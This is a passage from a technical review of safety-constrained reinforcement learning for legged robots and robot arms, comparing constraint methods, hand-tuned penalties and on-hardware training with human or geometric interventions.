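If the limit is 0.025 and the untrained policy has a cost of 0.4, the temporary limit is 0.4005. The barrier is steep near the temporary limit, so it pushes the cost down. The temporary limit falls with the cost until it reaches 0.025.

The program trains this network with information that only a simulator can provide, such as the friction of the ground. A second network, which runs on the robot, then learns to imitate the first using only the robot's own sensors. Only the first network trains under the constraints, so measurements on the hardware are especially important. Kim and colleagues recorded about 25 minutes of data while Raibo, a four-legged robot, walked along outdoor routes. The table gives the average share of joint readings outside their limits.

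| Constraint | Threshold | After training in simulation | On the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| Joint velocity | 0.025 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Joint torque | 0.025 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

The real robot stayed well within all three thresholds. Two of the values were even lower than in simulation, perhaps because the outdoor routes were easier than the simulated terrain. However, the thresholds are looser than they look. Raibo has 12 controlled joints, so a threshold of 0.025 would let a single joint exceed its limit 30% of the time. A torque value of 0.002 means that the joints together spent about 36 seconds above their torque limits over the 25 minutes.

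Chane-Sane and colleagues use a simpler method. Whenever the simulated robot violates a constraint, the program reduces all the rewards from that step onward by a fraction

δ = maxᵢ pᵢ · min(1, violationᵢ / recent largest violationᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the largest reduction that constraint i can cause. In expectation, reducing later reward by a fraction δ is the same as ending the episode with probability δ, which is why the method is called constraints as terminations (CaT). Suppose the torque limit is 3 newton-metres, the largest recent excess is 1 newton-metre, and p is 0.25. A torque of 3.5 newton-metres then reduces all later reward by 12.5%. Ten such steps in a row reduce it to 26% of its original value.

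For knee or body collisions and foot forces above 50 newtons, p is 1. For the other constraints, it rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. When Chane-Sane and colleagues set p to 1 for every constraint, the robot learned nothing. An untrained robot probably always violates at least one constraint, so the program never received a reward that it could improve.

The policies were tested on Solo-12, a light four-legged robot whose motor torque should not exceed 3 newton-metres. One version rewarded the robot for following a speed command, and the other treated the command as a further constraint. Each version made 40 attempts at each obstacle. "Over limit" is the share of time in which at least one joint exceeded the torque limit.

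| Obstacle | Speed as reward: success | Over limit | Speed as constraint: success | Over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, walking forwards | 100% | 0.08% | 97.5% | 0.5% |
| Stairs, walking sideways | 42.5% | 0.3% | 85% | 1.8% |
| Slope | 97.5% | 0.3% | 95% | 1.2% |
| Platform about as high as the robot's body | 77.5% | 1.1% | 85% | 3.4% |

The version that succeeded more often overall also exceeded the limit about three times as much. The other version often did not attempt to climb the stairs sideways, so part of its safety came from not doing the task. Cameras around the course tracked the robot's position, and a computer supplied the shape of the ground. Outdoors, the robot would have to sense the ground itself, and sensing errors could cause harder footfalls.

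*Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a constraint to limit the force of a robot's footfalls, because a hard footfall in low gravity could damage a leg or send the robot to a dangerous height. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026), a policy trained with softer constraints as well as hard ones exceeded its knee torque limit 0.006% of the time, compared with 13.92% for a policy trained without the softer constraints. The policy trained with both broke no hard constraints in 5,000 episodes. A test with that many episodes was almost certainly run in simulation, so the figures don't include errors from transferring the policy to a physical robot.

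*Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) limits abrupt movement at each time step, separately for the upper and lower body, and reports smooth walking on a real Unitree G1. It describes constrained training for humanoid hardware as an open challenge, although Mestres and colleagues have also run constrained policies on a G1.

### Constraints compared with hand-tuned penalties

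A fair comparison between constraints and hand-tuned penalties needs a baseline policy with well-chosen penalty weights, but some of the most striking figures come from tests without one. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, a four-legged ANYmal C robot had to keep its joint speeds below 6 radians per second. An ordinary PPO policy, whose training did not include the limit, violated it 533 times per episode. N-P3O, a version of P3O that puts rewards and costs on a common scale, violated it 0.49 times per episode and earned only 3% less reward.

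Their test on a real robot is fairer. A four-legged robot with wheels on its feet ran one policy trained with N-P3O and another trained with PPO and penalties. Both had a speed limit of 6 radians per second and a torque limit of 75 newton-metres, roughly a quarter below what the motors could physically do, so a short violation would not necessarily overload anything. When the robot crossed a 20-centimetre block, the N-P3O policy slowed down before stepping off, exceeded the speed limit in two short peaks and stayed within the torque limit. The PPO policy sped up before the drop and violated the limits much more. Lee and colleagues show this in plots without giving violation rates, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

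Kim and colleagues tested whether a design carries over to another robot. They tuned a reward with twelve terms for Raibo, then used it to train a policy for ANYmal C, which is about twice as heavy, adjusting only the torque weight for mass. In simulation, this policy followed commands poorly and moved the robot's joints far from their normal positions. The constrained version, adapted in the same way, worked well on both robots.

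On Raibo itself, the hand-tuned reward gave a tracking error of 0.36, compared with 0.50 for the constrained version. When the constrained version used the same type of tracking reward, its error fell to 0.37. Constraints thus gave no better tracking than a reward tuned carefully for that robot, but they removed the need to start the tuning again for the next robot.

Kim and colleagues also describe how an engineer would teach a simulated robot to trot without bumping its body or sliding its feet. With penalties, this took nine rounds of training. The engineer had to raise one penalty weight from 1 to 10,000, and setting another too high slowed the robot. With constraints, it took three rounds, because the engineer could write the sliding limit as 0.1 metres per second. An experienced engineer might have started with better weights, so the difference could be smaller in practice, but a limit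 in metres per second is easier to choose than a weight whose effect depends on all the other weights.

Constrained algorithms need some tuning too. Lee and colleagues tried five settings for most of the algorithms they tested, and only N-P3O worked well on the first attempt. *CaT* doesn't compare its method with hand-tuned penalties. Its main baseline is the team's own version of N-P3O, which got 13% less reward in simulation and exceeded the torque limit 8% of the time, compared with 0.5% for CaT.

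### Learning to walk without a simulator

*Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* trained a 60-kilogram Unitree B1, a four-legged robot, from scratch on the hardware. A fall by such a heavy robot can be destructive. The method, called ROGER, changes the balance between reward and penalties according to how close the robot is to its limits. It gives the speed reward a weight of 1 − Δ and shares the weight Δ among the penalties, where

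Δ = min(1, Σ (estimated tilt / tilt limit)²)

The sum covers sideways and forward tilt, each with a limit of 0.2 radians. The estimate allows for three standard deviations of variation between trials. If the estimated sideways tilt is 0.1 radians and the forward tilt is zero, speed has a weight of 0.75. At 0.2 radians, the weight on speed is zero and the update only reduces tilt. Unlike a Lagrangian multiplier, the weights don't have to build up over many updates.

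The controller also made learning easier. It used a rhythm generator with adjustable weights to set eight joint positions, rather than a large network. All the weights started at zero, so the robot began by standing still. The program explored by adding noise to the parameters, and it redrew this noise only once per trial to keep the movements smooth.

The robot completed five training runs of 300 trials each without falling. It walked at 0.1 metres per second after about 10 minutes and at 0.3 after about 40. Each run took almost an hour, including pauses for a person to turn the robot round near the edge of the test area. A wheeled frame with slack ropes would have caught the robot if it fell but didn't hold it up. If the 1,500 trials were independent, the absence of falls would rule out a fall rate above 0.2% per trial with 95% confidence.

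ROGER's advantage over a fixed penalty was in the robot's speed rather than its safety. In simulation, a well-chosen fixed penalty led to three violations in 25,000 time steps, and ROGER led to one in 50,000. But the robot reached 0.6 metres per second with ROGER and only about 0.3 with the fixed penalty. The fixed penalty had also needed a search over possible weights, and on a real robot each bad weight could make the robot fall.

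*Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* also argues that rival methods break limits while learning, and cites about 1,300 violations per 1,000 episodes for one of them. That number matches what Lee and colleagues reported for finished policies, so it isn't evidence about violations during learning.

The method assumes that small changes in the controller cause small changes in the motion. This suits a four-legged robot that starts from a stable stance. On a simulated one-legged hopper, where the assumption doesn't hold, ROGER reduced violations but didn't prevent falls. Other teams have used different safeguards. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* describes a six-legged robot whose extra legs kept it from falling while it learned to walk within 20 minutes. It also describes a small four-legged robot that learned about as fast but used a separate policy to get up after falls.

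### Human help and replayed recoveries

Robot arms can jam a plug against its socket or hit an obstacle while they learn. In a system called HIL-SERL, a person watches the robot and takes over by remote control when it gets stuck or enters a dangerous state. The program learns from these corrections as well as from its own attempts. This works well for precise tasks, but someone has to watch the robot throughout training.

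Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, replace most of this supervision with geometric rules. Their system, AutoSERL, records one demonstration that keeps a safe distance from obstacles. During training, a window slides forward along the recorded path, and the program measures the distance from the robot's hand to the nearest point in the window. If that point is ahead of the hand and more than 2 centimetres away, the program moves the hand to within 5 millimetres of it, and the policy continues from there.

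A second rule handles jams. If the hand advances less than 5 millimetres over 20 steps near the object, the program moves it back to a safe point on the path and replays the demonstrated motion up to the point of stable contact. Once the robot completes a task with fewer than ten interventions, the program switches both rules off.

Liu and colleagues tested AutoSERL on a Franka arm and a UR5 arm with a dexterous hand. HIL-SERL and its predecessor SERL, which learns without interventions, each started with 20 demonstrations. The table gives the training time needed for 50 successes in 50 attempts, and the number of successes SERL had after training for as long as AutoSERL.

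| Task | AutoSERL, minutes | HIL-SERL, minutes | SERL successes out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a USB plug | 8 | 6 | 20 |
| Insert a power plug | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Hang up a hanger | 33 | 48 | 0 |
| Hang up a correction tape | 25 | 60 | 6 |
| Hang up a spoon | 35 | 70 | 0 |
| Pull open a drawer | 45 | 45 | 0 |

The robot's starting position and the objects stayed the same throughout these tests, which made the tasks easier, and people still had to label each attempt as a success or failure. The results are much better evidence of fast learning than of safe learning. The number of interventions fell as training progressed, but the paper doesn't report the total, any damage, or how often the robot hit something or pressed too hard.

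Some of the protection probably came from ordinary limits on movement. In the plug tasks, the hand could move only 3 centimetres to either side of its starting point and turn by less than 1 degree. Each command moved it by at most about 1 centimetre. The AutoSERL rules check distance and progress but not force, so a hand that stays close to the demonstrated path could press a plug against the edge of its socket for 20 steps before the recovery started.

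One rule can also create a danger that another rule has to fix. When Liu and colleagues removed the recovery motion but kept the guidance along the path, learning went worse than with plain SERL, because the guidance could lead the robot into positions where it got stuck. In the drawer task, when they never switched the rules off, performance peaked and then declined because the policy had come to rely on corrections, much as a policy can on a safety filter.

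Replaying one motion can't fix every kind of failure. Liu and colleagues mention two other 2026 systems, FARL and UniIntervene, that learn recovery policies from several recorded motions. These policies can respond to more situations but become less reliable when a failure differs from those in the training data. A robot that gets stuck in a new way may therefore still need human help.

### When each route makes sense

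Simulation is the better choice if the task needs a lot of practice and the robot's physics can be modelled well. The B1 learned slow walking on flat ground from roughly 21,000 time steps. Raibo's policy, which can run over grass at 2 metres per second and climb slippery slopes, used about 76,000 times as many. No current method in this section could safely collect that much experience on one robot. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* accepts that simulation may be preferable when violations during learning do no harm, and recommends ROGER for robots that must keep learning or adapt a policy in the real world.

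Training on the robot makes most sense when the task is hard to simulate accurately. Fitting a plug depends on small errors in grip, contact and camera position that are hard to model, and eight minutes of training on the arm may take less effort than building an accurate simulation. Training on the robot also suits a machine whose gears have worn or whose load keeps changing, because the hardware always has the correct friction and delay. But the task must have a small search space, a safe way to start again after each trial, and failures that the robot can survive, and teaching a heavy humanoid to run meets none of these conditions.

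Many projects can combine the two by training a policy in simulation and then adjusting it slightly on the robot. The air hockey robot in the previous section was trained this way with its safety constraints active. A robot that starts with a good policy has less to explore, but its first real runs still need protection. The limits used in training should be stricter than those of the hardware, as they were in the tests by Lee and colleagues. A filter can also catch some of the remaining violations, as it did on the Kinova arm.

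Engineers also have to test a policy trained in simulation on the robot long enough to find rare failures. If a policy breaks a gear once every ten hours on average, a 25-minute test has only a 4% chance of revealing it. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30 hours, far longer than the B1 needed to learn to walk.
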